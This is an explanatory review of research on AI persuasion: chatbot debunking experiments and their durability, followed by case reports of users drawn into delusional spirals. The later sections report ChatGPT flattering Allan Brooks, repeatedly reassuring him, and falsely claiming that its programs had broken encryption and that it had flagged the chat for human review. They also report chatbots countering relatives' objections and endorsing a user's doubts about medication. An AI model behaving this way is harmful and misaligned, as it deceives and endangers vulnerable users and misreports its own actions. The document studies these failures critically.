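| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

Debaters trailed by 6.0 points in this comparison, rather than 4.6, because it uses only the AI conversations from the same study. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The restriction cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants' ratings of how much they learned and how strong the arguments were fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood.

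These results fit the view that AI persuades through the amount of information it supplies, and they suggest that we don't need to explain its success by a special advantage from being a machine. They also qualify Boissin and colleagues' remark about a human expert with the same facts. The debaters had the facts, or could have collected them beforehand, but they couldn't type them fast enough in a live chat. This limit would not apply to a relative who sends a careful message the next day.

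However, across the different groups of persuaders, the total number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, and participants barely noticed when a partner's claims were false. The content explanation therefore needs qualifying, because people may respond to what looks like good evidence and often can't tell whether it is good.

Hackenburg and colleagues studied opinions about policy, where neither side is simply wrong, and their persuaders were all strangers to the participants. No comparable study has compared a chatbot with a believer's own friends or family. Earlier comparisons were also less one-sided. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference between AI and human persuaders. Results varied greatly between studies, and conversations were more persuasive than single messages.

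### Why a name may matter more on a verdict than on an argument

The label made no detectable difference in Boissin and colleagues' detailed debates, but Grok's name divided people reading fact-checks. This may be because people who see a bare verdict have little except its source to judge it by, while people who see an argument can judge the reasons for themselves. This explanation is inferred from separate experiments, none of which tested it.

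The earlier formula for conflicting testimony shows how the label on a correction could change its effect. Suppose a reader is 80% sure of a claim, which makes the odds 4 to 1, and then sees a fact-checker's one-word verdict, "false". If the reader thinks the fact-checker named on the label is right 80% of the time, the odds fall to 1 and belief falls to 50%. If the label names a fact-checker the reader thinks is right only 55% of the time, the odds fall to 4 × 0.45/0.55, or about 3.3, and belief falls only to 77%, which is 27 points higher than under the more trusted label.

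Now suppose the fact-checker explains its reasons, and that an explanation from a trusted source would divide the odds by 4, as the verdict would. Part of the explanation is reasoning that readers can check for themselves, such as the point that a steel beam can give way without melting. Suppose this part halves the odds whoever makes it. The rest is facts that readers must take on trust, such as the temperature at which steel loses half its strength. These facts halve the odds again if readers trust the source, but lower them by only about 10% if they don't. Belief ends at 50% with trust and 64% without it, so the label now makes a difference of 14 points.

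The calculation assumes that once a speaker has given reasons, their verdict adds nothing. It also implies that an argument made entirely of unfamiliar statistics would depend on its source almost as much as a verdict does. A chatbot that produces dozens of claims in a few minutes may be making nearly that kind of argument, since hardly anyone will check them all.

DiGiuseppe and Robison's results are compatible with this explanation, because a direct attack on ChatGPT's neutrality removed only 28% of the effect of a detailed conversation. Ballot and colleagues' results fit it poorly, because the label nearly doubled the effect even though their participants also had three rounds of argument. The effect of short messages doesn't always depend on their stated source either. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, researchers attributed AI-written messages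 about public policy to an AI or to a human, and nearly everyone believed the label they saw. The messages shifted support for the policies by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label reduced this by only about 1 point, which was not statistically significant. However, those messages argued for a policy rather than just giving a verdict.

The motives a label suggests could matter as much as the length of the message. People can infer something about the speaker's motives from "Grok" or "biased against your party," but perhaps not from "AI" or "expert," and the experiments with short fact-checks happened to use the more political names. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need to put the same names on both a one-word verdict and a full argument.

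The closest existing evidence goes against the inference. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared AI assistants that argued for an answer in conversation with assistants that gave a fixed hint. Conversation persuaded people 42% of the time and hints 17%. On one measure, an assistant's record of having been helpful also mattered more in conversation, where people had more of its reasoning to examine. The record shifted their confidence by 37 points in conversation and 18 with a hint, although the difference was barely significant. It mattered only when participants got feedback on their answers, so they were judging the assistant by experience and not by its name.

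## Antisemitism, election denial and how long the change lasts

Some false beliefs are part of belonging to a group. A Republican who stops believing that Democrats stole the 2020 election may fall out with friends, and has reason to distrust an outsider who attacks the belief. Corrections of such beliefs should be the most likely to need a messenger from inside the group. A chatbot has no party, religion or family, so researchers can use it to test how well evidence works without such a messenger.

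### Antisemitic conspiracy theories

Rabb, Levontin and colleagues (2025), in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, asked American adults about six theories, including that historians exaggerate the Holocaust and that Israeli operatives carried out the September 11 attacks. About half rated at least one theory above 50 out of 100, and these 1,224 people took part in the experiment. It followed the same procedure as the earlier experiments.

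People's reasons for their beliefs varied widely. One of the theories holds that Jewish groups are deliberately changing the makeup of the American population to win elections. Of the claims people made in support of it, 60% came up only once, so a standard rebuttal would not address most of them.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first debated their belief with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to make the strongest case it could and to focus on facts instead of scolding. The second chatted with Claude about working from home. The third had the same chat, then read that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous, with no reasons given for the verdict.

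The debate lowered belief by 13.1 points (16%) more than the chat about working from home, and by 9.3 points (12%) more than the verdict alone. The verdict alone therefore lowered belief by about 4 points more than the chat, less than a third of the debate's effect. The verdict made it as clear as the debate did what the researchers wanted to hear, so a wish to please can't explain most of the change.

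The effect was about as large as for the assorted theories in the 2024 experiments, and Rabb and colleagues conclude that evidence can weaken even beliefs deeply rooted in prejudice. But most of their participants were not hostile to Jews. Only 266 of the 1,224 rated Jews below 50 on a 100-point favorability scale. The debate worked somewhat less well on people with unfavorable views, and on the quarter who believed most strongly in the six theories overall. The Wall Street Journal described one participant whose belief that Jews control the media fell from 89 to 20, a far larger drop than was typical.

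The conversations also affected some people's attitudes toward Jews. *Experimental AI Chatbots Significantly Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (2025), from the Anti-Defamation League, which supported the study, reports a 25% rise in favorability among people who started with unfavorable views. Their favorability rose 7.3 points more than the control group's. These figures imply a starting average of about 29, so the group's average view of Jews was still unfavorable afterwards. Across all participants, favorability did not change significantly.

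Programs against prejudice usually rely on contact between groups or empathy exercises, whereas Claude mostly supplied facts. Rabb and colleagues infer that conspiracy theories help cause prejudice, so refuting the theories reduces the prejudice. That is plausible, but Claude's replies could also have improved attitudes directly, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Republicans and the 2020 election

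*Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments run before the 2024 presidential election with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. About 87% had voted for Donald Trump that year. Trump had made the fraud claim, so the researchers were asking participants to contradict their party's leader.

In one version of the conversation, GPT-4 Turbo argued against the participant's own evidence of fraud. In another, it also received a summary of what the participant had written about their values and instructions to fit its arguments to those values without revealing that it had the summary. The second version was the closest the experiments came to an insider's appeal, although the instructions did not tell the model to pose as a Republican.

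The researchers compared both versions with a conversation with a different model, GPT-4o, which had instructions to say that the theory was false without using reasoning or counterevidence. They call this a simple statement that the theory was wrong, though it was a full conversation. The second experiment left out the values version and added a control group that chatted about cats and dogs. The table shows how many more points belief fell in the first group named than in the second.

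| Comparison | Participant's own claim about fraud | "Fraud changed the outcome in 2020" |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: information vs. statement | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Experiment 1: values vs. statement | 2.2 (not significant) | 2.4 (not significant) |
| Experiment 1: information vs. values | 2.0 (not significant) | 1.3 (not significant) |
| Experiment 2: information vs. cats and dogs | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Experiment 2: information vs. statement | 4.6 | 1.3 (not significant) |
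| Experiment 2: statement vs. cats and dogs | −0.2 (not significant) | 2.3 (not significant) |

According to the abstract of *Dialogues on Democracy*, both kinds of tailored dialogue beat the simple statement, but the detailed results clearly support this only for the information version. The values version had a smaller advantage, which was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

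Only the first of the two experiments supports the abstract's further claim that the strongest deniers changed the most. In that experiment, the information version lowered certainty by 6.2 points among "die-hards" and 2.8 among everyone else. In the second, it lowered certainty by 2.9 points among die-hards and 5.2 among everyone else.

The effect, about 4 points, was roughly a third the size of Claude's effect on belief in antisemitic theories. It was also narrow, since participants became no more confident that officials would count the votes fairly in 2024, the belief with the most practical importance at the time.

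A University of Maryland study, *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, concluded more pessimistically that short factual rebuttals rarely dislodge beliefs tied to partisan identity. However, only 15 people discussed election fraud with ChatGPT, and 10 others discussed music. With groups that small, the study could reliably detect only an effect larger than one standard deviation, so it would almost certainly have missed a change of 4 points.

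### Does the messenger have to be one of us?

These experiments show that a corrector who shares none of the believer's identities can still weaken a belief tied to one of those identities. They don't rule out that a shared identity would help, because neither study had a Republican or a fellow believer present the same evidence.

Such a messenger has more room to help with election denial, where the chatbot achieved less. A Republican who admits that Trump lost gives something up, as Senator Isakson did when he rejected the death panel rumor, and a chatbot can't make that sacrifice. The two studies used different models and recruited different people (the Republicans' average age was 56), so partisan identity may not explain the smaller effect.

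The values version is only indirect evidence about messengers, since an outsider can appeal to a person's patriotism without belonging to their party. But it suggests that such appeals add little. Given the margin of error, the values version could plausibly have been at most about one point more effective than the information version, and it may well have been less effective.

An in-group messenger may be more useful before the argument starts, because outside an experiment a believer can ignore the chatbot. Rabb and colleagues suggest that trusted messengers could recommend debunking chatbots. A pastor or an old friend could do this without knowing anything about the Rothschilds or having to win the argument. None of these studies tested whether believers would follow the recommendation.

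### Theories that are only days old

A chatbot arguing about the Holocaust can draw on decades of historical research, but it has much less evidence to use against a theory about last week's shooting. If chatbots persuade people by supplying evidence, they should be much less effective against theories about such recent events.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested this after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Within 11 days of each attack, the researchers found people with conspiratorial views about it, 472 after the first and 1,042 after the second. Half of the participants debated their theory with one of Google's Gemini models for at least five rounds. A quarter debated cats and dogs with the model, and a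 quarter read a list of 15 checked facts about the attack.

Compared with the cats-and-dogs group, belief fell by 7.0 points more in the Trump experiment and 7.5 more in the Kirk experiment. These effects were roughly half the size of those on antisemitic theories and on the older theories in the 2024 experiments. Republicans tended to believe the theories more strongly, but the effect did not differ reliably by party.

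Some of the gap between old and new theories may come from who took part. The experiments on older theories included only people who leaned toward believing. Costello and colleagues also included people whose written answers an AI model classified as "maybe" conspiratorial. In the Trump experiment, these people were close to the midpoint on average, so their belief had less room to fall.

The researchers suggest that new beliefs may be easier to change because they are not yet firmly held and because believers also have little evidence. If so, this would partly make up for the chatbot's shortage of facts, but the experiments can't measure the two influences separately.

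The chatbot's arguments did change with the evidence available. Investigators had found almost nothing about the motives of the man who shot Trump. In conversations about that shooting, the share of Gemini's sentences that used facts and reasoning was 9.7 percentage points lower than in debates about older theories. Gemini put more emphasis on how little anyone knew, asked more questions, and more often urged people to rely on credible sources. More was known about Kirk's killer, and Gemini's arguments in that case were much like its arguments against older theories.

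This is consistent with the finding that debunking depends on evidence. The researchers counted pointing out a lack of evidence for a plot as reasoning, and a chatbot can do that even when it knows very little. For example, when nobody knows a gunman's motive, it can accurately respond to a confident theory by saying that it's too early to be sure.

The list of facts lowered belief by only about 1 point more than the cats-and-dogs chat did. The debate lowered it by 5.6 points more than the list in the Trump experiment and 6.5 points more in the Kirk experiment. This suggests that answering a person's own reasons matters a good deal, which earlier experiments had left open. The comparison doesn't isolate that effect, though, because the chatbot was also trying to persuade people and could reply to their objections.

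AI systems can be wrong about recent events. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, the model wrongly denied that anyone had murdered him, presumably because its training data ended before his death. Excluding these conversations did not substantially change the immediate effects, but the participants in them received a false correction.

Uko (2026) wrote in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, a report for the technology site New Atlas, that chatbots can counter theories before they become entrenched. The experiments support the claim that chatbots can counter the theories, but they measured belief in each theory only minutes after the conversation, so nobody knows whether it became entrenched later.

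### What is left after a month

A rating taken at the end of a chat can't show whether a changed belief will last, so researchers have to ask about the same belief again later. They need a separate test to find out whether someone has learned to check claims, because a person can abandon one theory for good and still fall for the next. In that test, the person has to judge new claims alone, some true and some false. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*.

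| Study | Immediate effect | Same belief measured again | New claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | 16.8 and 12.3 points | After 10 days and 2 months (first experiment) | Belief in other conspiracy theories only |
| Rabb and colleagues | 13.1 points | After 35–44 days | Not tested |
| Hopkins and colleagues | 4.4 points | No | Not tested |
| Costello and colleagues, 2026 | 7.0 and 7.5 points | No | Belief in other conspiracy theories only |
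| Rani and colleagues | Accuracy up 21 points with AI help | No | Accuracy without AI help |

Rabb and colleagues invited everyone back, and 896 of the 1,224 participants returned. To estimate how much of the change had lasted, the researchers fitted an equation of this form:

change after a month = constant + *k* × immediate change + adjustment for starting belief

*k* would be 1 if everyone had kept all of their immediate change, and 0 if none of that change had remained. The estimate was 0.49, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.53, so about half of the effect remained.

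Yet the people who had debated Claude kept 80% of the change a month later. Their average belief was 82.3 before the conversation, 67.4 just after it and 70.3 a month later, so 12.0 points of the 14.9-point fall remained.

The two figures differ mainly because belief in the control group also fell during the month, through regression to the mean. If half of the original 13.1-point advantage remained, the debunking accounts for about 6.4 points of the treated group's lasting fall, and the other 5.6 points or so would have happened without it. Treated participants were still much less convinced than at the start, but the conversation caused only part of that change.

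The estimate of *k* has a weakness because it measures how long any change lasted, including chance changes among people who had only discussed working from home. Costello and colleagues used the same method in the Kirk study and call the results only suggestive. When Rabb and colleagues simply compared the groups after a month, the treated group still believed the theories significantly less, but the improvement in attitudes toward Jews was no longer significant, even among people who had started with unfavorable views.

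The 2024 study reported that the effect had not faded after two months, but its data have since been corrected. The journal Science attached an expression of concern to the paper. Meagan Phelan, writing for the journal's publisher, explained that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers said their reanalysis still supported the findings, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The corrected data, which Costello and colleagues released in September 2026, cover 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of 2,190, and the headline findings are the same.

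It isn't clear why one study found that the effect hadn't faded and the other found that it had halved. Antisemitic beliefs may recover faster, perhaps because believers keep meeting people who share them. Rabb and colleagues also used a newer method of estimating persistence, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

### Judging the next claim

Debunking one conspiracy theory might make people warier of others. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, the authorities charged a second man with trying to kill him. Costello, Rabb and colleagues questioned 270 people who had believed a conspiracy theory about the first attempt. Those who had debated that theory had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second attempt would stay hidden from most people (an odds ratio of 0.48).

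An earlier abstract of *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* described these participants as "half as likely" to believe conspiracies about the second attempt, which is a stronger claim than an odds ratio of 0.48. If 60% of the control group held such a belief, their odds would be 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Multiplying by 0.48 gives odds of 0.72, or a probability of 42%, whereas "half as likely" would mean 30%.

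The result did not replicate in the Kirk study. About a month after the debates, and shortly after a deadly attack on a Latter-day Saint church in Michigan, 872 participants answered questions about that attack. Those who had debated their theory about Kirk were just as suspicious about the attack as the others. They scored 3.3 points lower on belief in other popular conspiracy theories, but the gap shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned for the follow-up.

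Even a reliable drop in belief in conspiracy theories would not mean that people had learned to check whether they are true. Someone who has become more reluctant to believe in conspiracies in general will reject more false theories, but may also reject true ones.

Rani and colleagues tested people's ability to tell real news from fake. Sixty-seven adults in the United States and the United Kingdom completed three sessions over four weeks. In each session they judged whether four news headlines, each with an image, were real or fake, discussed them with a GPT-4o-based chatbot that could search the web, and judged them again. Then they judged new headlines, also with images, by themselves.

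The chatbot persuaded participants who started with the wrong answer to change it in 81% of conversations, but participants' own judgment did not improve. At the start of the last session, before any help from the AI, they were 6.8 points less accurate than at the start of the first. That decline was not statistically significant. The plausible range ran from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7, so any real improvement would have been small.

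Accuracy on the new items that followed each chat fell further, and was 15.3 points lower in the fourth week than in the first, almost entirely because participants missed more fakes. Rani and colleagues see a risk that people come to depend on the AI. But everyone in the study used the chatbot, so there was no comparison group that did the same task for four weeks without it. The researchers acknowledge that tiredness may have contributed, and participants partly recovered between sessions. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that people failed to learn than that the AI made them worse.

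The study also gave participants little reason to learn. Before it began, the researchers removed the six items that the chatbot misjudged, so participants could do well by agreeing with it. They told the chatbot to persuade people of the right answer rather than teach them how to find it.

An exploratory analysis suggests that conversation style might matter. Participants whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be more accurate before getting help (a correlation of 0.46), while those whose chatbot compared claims with known facts tended to be less accurate (−0.40). But people who were already good at spotting fakes may simply have had different conversations. If style does make the difference, designers face a trade-off, because supplying facts works best for correcting the belief at hand.

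## Allan Brooks and other users misled by a chatbot

The chatbots in the debunking experiments argued against false beliefs because researchers had told them to. In ordinary use, chatbots have helped people build up false beliefs, sometimes over weeks. These conversations are often called delusional spirals, though the term is not a diagnosis of the user. Many observers blame sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy comes partly from training, in which people rate chatbots' answers and tend to prefer flattering ones.

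Some of these users later stopped believing what a chatbot had told them, in several cases after friends or relatives had objected without success. In the best-documented case, a second chatbot helped end the belief.

### Three weeks with ChatGPT

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter living near Toronto, gave The New York Times his whole ChatGPT history for *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens* (2025). It covered about 300 hours of conversation over 21 days in May 2025. Brooks had written 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million.

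On May 6, Brooks watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son and asked ChatGPT to explain the number. When he remarked that mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board who reviewed the transcript, considers that reply the point where ChatGPT's tone shifted from fairly accurate to flattering. The conversation soon led to a theory in which numbers change over time. That first night, Brooks, who had not finished high school, asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT said he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed famous people without degrees.

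Brooks wanted proof, so ChatGPT wrote programs meant to break the encryption that protects banks and governments. The programs made little progress, but ChatGPT reported success, and Brooks couldn't read the code well enough to notice. The mathematician Terence Tao, who later looked at the work for the newspaper, said that it blurred the technical and everyday meanings of terms, and that language models often cheat when asked to verify a result.

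From May 15, Brooks sent warnings about the supposedly broken encryption to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and cryptographers across North America, using messages that ChatGPT had drafted. One mathematician at an American federal agency asked for proof, and nobody else answered. ChatGPT told Brooks that people were silent because his findings were so serious, and that a security agency was probably watching him. He began checking the street through his curtains before going out, according to *Man vs. Machine*, an article in Toronto Life (Milton, 2026).

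Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time. On May 13 he asked whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop that existed only inside their conversation. ChatGPT denied this, though it was close to the truth. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later ran the company's safety tools on a stretch of more than 200 messages. Milton reports that the tools flagged unwavering agreement in 86% of ChatGPT's replies and praise for Brooks as someone unique in 91%.

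Brooks's fifty reassurances all came from one source, which made them weaker evidence than fifty independent endorsements. Bayes' theorem can illustrate the difference with invented numbers. Suppose Brooks thought his theory was 50% likely to be sound and consulted advisers who were each right 80% of the time. One endorsement should raise his belief to 80%. Endorsements from three independent advisers would multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, and raise it to 98%. But if one adviser gives the same endorsement three times, his belief should stay at 80%. If that adviser would have endorsed the theory whether or not it was sound, his belief should stay at 50%. Brooks had no easy way to discover that he was in this last situation. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a formal model in which a sycophantic chatbot can mislead even a perfectly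 rational user.

### Two questions to Gemini

Around May 17, Brooks took his theory to Gemini, the Google chatbot he used at work. He later realized his questions had been leading. Gemini replied that if the theory was viable, he would be an almost unprecedented kind of genius. ChatGPT agreed, and for a while Brooks felt better.

A week later Brooks was less sure. ChatGPT claimed to have decoded a message from aliens, and he had written to a famous astronomer and dozens of junior researchers about it. Again nobody answered, and he thought at least the junior researchers should have. NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) also reports that he began to lose his certainty when people did not respond.

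On May 24 Brooks opened a new chat with Gemini and asked a neutral, hypothetical question: if someone had made such a discovery with ChatGPT, how likely was it to be wrong? Gemini said the chance that it was real was "extremely low (approaching 0%)". It added that the other AI probably didn't understand the problem and was mirroring its user's excitement. Brooks took this back to ChatGPT, which defended the work. For about half an hour he copied each chatbot's replies to the other, until he could no longer believe ChatGPT.

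Along with its denial, Gemini told Brooks where the seemingly successful test results he had seen came from. If it had only said "that's impossible," those results would have remained unexplained, much as "the closet was empty" left the explosions unexplained for readers of the warehouse story.

ChatGPT then admitted that it had made everything up. It wrote that it had reinforced a narrative that seemed airtight "because it became a feedback loop" (quoted in Gold, *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion*). This admission came too late to explain much of Brooks's change of mind, because he already had Gemini's arguments. It may also have been another case of sycophancy, since by then agreeing with Brooks meant agreeing that the theory was false.

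As part of its admission, ChatGPT falsely told Brooks that it had flagged the conversation for human review at OpenAI as a serious incident. ChatGPT could not do this, but Adler found the messages so convincing that he asked the company whether its chatbot had gained the ability (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*).

### Why a new conversation gave a different answer

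New York Times reporters gave excerpts of Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and asked each model to write the next reply. Both models answered much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation they started, so Gemini was not simply a more skeptical chatbot than ChatGPT. In reply to a message in which Brooks said he was obsessed with the project and hadn't eaten that day, both models confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat.

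On May 24, different earlier text shaped the model's reply. Most of Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT was a story about a great discovery. Toner compares chatbots to improvising actors, who build on what the scene has already established. Advice to get some sleep and call a friend would not fit that kind of story.

Gemini answered in a fresh context, meaning a new conversation that did not include the earlier exchange. It received in a single message the whole claim that an untrained man and a chatbot had solved famous problems in a few weeks, which is absurd when stated all at once. ChatGPT had reached the same claim through thousands of small steps, each only slightly bolder than the last.

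The content of earlier messages can mislead a model even when there are few of them. The reporters gave Claude and Gemini fewer than 20 messages at a time, and that was enough to mislead both models. People often also blame the length of the users' conversations, and Gold reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its safeguards can become unreliable in long ones.

The reporters' test was informal. They did not say how many excerpts they tried, and both models are now out of date. Newer models do better in some tests. Research assistants who graded long simulated chats for *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) saw GPT-5 calm a user in one conversation, but in another it redirected and encouraged the user in the same sentence. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* covered a study in which a newer ChatGPT model and Claude resisted a simulated user's delusions, while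 Grok and Gemini encouraged them.

Brooks's first visit to Gemini shows that switching chatbots isn't enough if the user assumes the answer in the question. Starting a new chat may not be enough either. OpenAI had recently given ChatGPT a memory that carries information between conversations, so a new ChatGPT chat might have retained information from Brooks's conversations with "Lawrence", his name for the chatbot. By the time Brooks opened a new chat, he had more doubts, and he also changed his wording, so his case can't show how much the fresh context contributed.

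### What friends and relatives had tried

During the first conversation, Brooks sent screenshots to four old friends he trusted, hoping for an outside view, and they were enthusiastic. Louis, his best friend of 20 years, told Brooks he might be onto something and later admitted he had been a little jealous. ChatGPT drew up business plans with jobs for the friends. They worried about how much time Brooks was spending on the project, but they had started to share his belief and so were poorly placed to correct it.

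His older brother did object. After a visit, he was shocked and told Brooks to snap out of it. Brooks told ChatGPT that his brother suspected mania with delusions of grandeur. ChatGPT replied with a long message explaining why his brother thought so and arguing that he was mistaken, and it offered to help write a simpler version of the story for his brother. Brooks started playing down the theory when he talked with his brother.

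Gemini's correction differed from the brother's in almost every way, so its success may not have depended on its being an AI. As far as Milton reports, the brother talked about Brooks's state of mind, not the mathematics. He spoke up about a week before Gemini's correction, and before the second round of unanswered messages. He also gave his opinion unasked, whereas Brooks went to Gemini because he already had doubts. The brother wasn't there to reply when ChatGPT argued against him, but when it argued against Gemini, Brooks took its argument back to Gemini, which answered it. A person who knew as much as Gemini and stayed for that half hour might have done just as well.

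The experts Brooks wrote to aren't examples of failed human correction either, because almost none of them replied. A short reply from a cryptographer might have ended the episode a week sooner, or ChatGPT might have explained it away too.

A friend's expertise isn't always enough to correct a user's false belief. 404 Media's *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'* describes a man called David who agreed to look at a friend's programming project. It came with thousands of pages of ChatGPT conversations, and the code either didn't run or did nothing. David asked his friend how he could know that ChatGPT wasn't lying. The two had often discussed religion and theories of the world, but the friend treated his new physics as obviously true, and David felt he was talking to a member of a cult.

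Other relatives couldn't object because they didn't know what the user believed. James, a married father in upstate New York who works in technology, came to believe that ChatGPT was conscious and spent about $900 on a computer to free it from OpenAI. He told his wife he was building something like Amazon's Alexa. ChatGPT praised this cover story, saying it would give them more time. His friends knew that he was excited about an AI project, but not what he believed about it.

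### Other ways out

Several other users have described what ended their belief. The table draws on Milton, NPR, Dupré's *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*, and Bond's (2026) *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her*.

| User | Belief | What ended it, by the user's account |
|---|---|---|
| James | ChatGPT was conscious and needed rescuing | Reading about Brooks in the newspaper |
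| Chad Nicholls | He was teaching AI models to feel empathy | Seeing Brooks on television |
| Micky Small | She was about to meet a soulmate from past lives | The soulmate failed to appear a second time |
| Joe Alary | He was close to a unified theory of physics | Programmers he had hired found nothing usable in his files |
| Tom Millar | An equation linked his trauma to quantum science | His wife left him |

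James was nine weeks into his project when he read the New York Times article. About halfway through, he recognized himself in it. He sent it to his friends, who each wrote back to say they were sorry, and he decided to see a professional.

The article gave James a different explanation for what he had experienced, without arguing about whether chatbots are conscious. If ChatGPT tells all sorts of people that they have a secret and historic mission, hearing it from ChatGPT is no evidence of having one. Nicholls, a software engineer in Ohio, reasoned similarly when he saw how closely what ChatGPT told Brooks matched what it had told him, and asked himself what the odds were. He had already noticed that his invention failed whenever he tested it. According to CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, he kept asking ChatGPT whether the project was real, and it kept saying yes.

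Neither the article nor the television report was tailored to its audience, and neither could answer questions. People can therefore give up such beliefs without patient conversation, although both men happened to come across a story very like their own.

Small, a screenwriter in southern California, gave up her belief when a prediction failed. In April 2025 ChatGPT started telling her about her past lives. It said she would meet her soulmate on April 27 at a nature preserve on the coast, and when she found no bench there, it moved the meeting to a nearby beach. She waited past sunset, but nobody came. When she asked what had happened, ChatGPT dropped its "Solara" persona and apologized for leading her to expect something that wasn't true. It then resumed the persona and told her the soulmate wasn't ready.

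Small kept believing ChatGPT's story. On May 24 she waited in a Los Angeles bookstore for a meeting set for 3:14 p.m., and again nobody came. ChatGPT told her that it had misled her twice, and this time she didn't go back to believing the story.

ChatGPT's first admission was a plain retraction, but the chatbot contradicted it moments later. The admission also left the false hope in place because it didn't explain why ChatGPT had described the soulmate in such detail. Small's case can't show what would have happened if ChatGPT had stuck to its apology, but it suggests that one failed prediction may not be enough to dispel a false belief when the source of the prediction is there to supply an excuse.

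Alary's case is the clearest success for human correctors. Over five months he lost 60 pounds and spent more than $25,000 on equipment. His therapist called the police because he sounded manic, and he spent time in a psychiatric ward, but he refused the medication after his chatbot endorsed his doubts about it. Later he sent his work to programmers in the United States. They saw that he had been overwriting the same file day after day, and that what remained was meaningless. Once he understood this, he deleted the chatbot's files. Unlike the therapist and the police, the programmers had evidence about the project itself.

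### The Human Line Project

Brooks posted his story on Reddit, where he met Étienne Brisson, a young Canadian whose relative had spent weeks in hospital after a similar episode. Brisson had founded the Human Line Project, which collects such cases, campaigns for safeguards and runs an online support group. The group had about 200 members in early 2026, both former believers and friends and relatives of believers. Its moderators say it doesn't replace professional care.

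Moderators meet applicants on a video call before letting them in. They introduced the calls because people still in a spiral had joined and posted long messages, often written by AI, arguing that their discoveries were real. New members write an introduction and read everyone else's. The stories are so similar that many newcomers begin to doubt their own, as James did when he read about Brooks. Some drop out and return to their chatbot for a few days. The moderators then write to tell them they can come back, and Brooks says they often do.

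These peers are unusual in-group messengers. They don't share a political party or family with the believer, but they have made the same mistake, so admitting it to them hurts the believer's pride less. James also values that they disagree with him and take time to reply, after months with a chatbot that agreed immediately.

Brisson and Brooks both told Dupré that the group does best with people who have already started to doubt. Brooks gets about as many emails from people who insist their discoveries are genuine as from people like Nicholls. He finds scientific beliefs easier to dislodge than spiritual ones, because spiritual beliefs often can't be checked. Small's belief was also spiritual, but it could be checked because it involved a specific place and time.

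One of the group's first members, who goes by Dex, joined because his wife believed she was in contact with spirits through ChatGPT. He has since helped many strangers, and he understands these episodes far better than most spouses could. He never found anything that persuaded his wife, and they are divorcing.

Ending the belief and recovering from it also seem to require different kinds of help. Gemini gave Brooks the argument that convinced him the belief was false, but learning this left him ashamed and, for a time, suicidal. He credits other people with getting him through that.

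### Chat logs and interviews

Individual stories can't show what is typical, so researchers at Stanford and elsewhere have collected larger samples. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or whose relatives said so. The logs contained 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 behaviors, such as a user expressing a delusional belief or a chatbot claiming to be conscious, and had a Gemini model label every message.

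The model flagged signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. In 37.5% of them, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had grand significance. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. This is a correlation, and people already absorbed in a chat may be more likely to write such messages.

These percentages may be too high. When the researchers checked 280 labels on randomly chosen messages, Gemini had marked the behavior as present for 49 of them, while a majority of the human raters did so for only 25. Accuracy also varied a lot between behaviors.

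In one log, a user discussing AI consciousness with the chatbot shared articles and accounts from personal contacts that supported the opposite view. The chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the user that powerful people wanted to suppress the discovery. It had responded to the warning from Brooks's brother in much the same way. When a believer takes a friend's objection to the chatbot, the chatbot can answer it at length, and the friend may never learn what the chatbot said.

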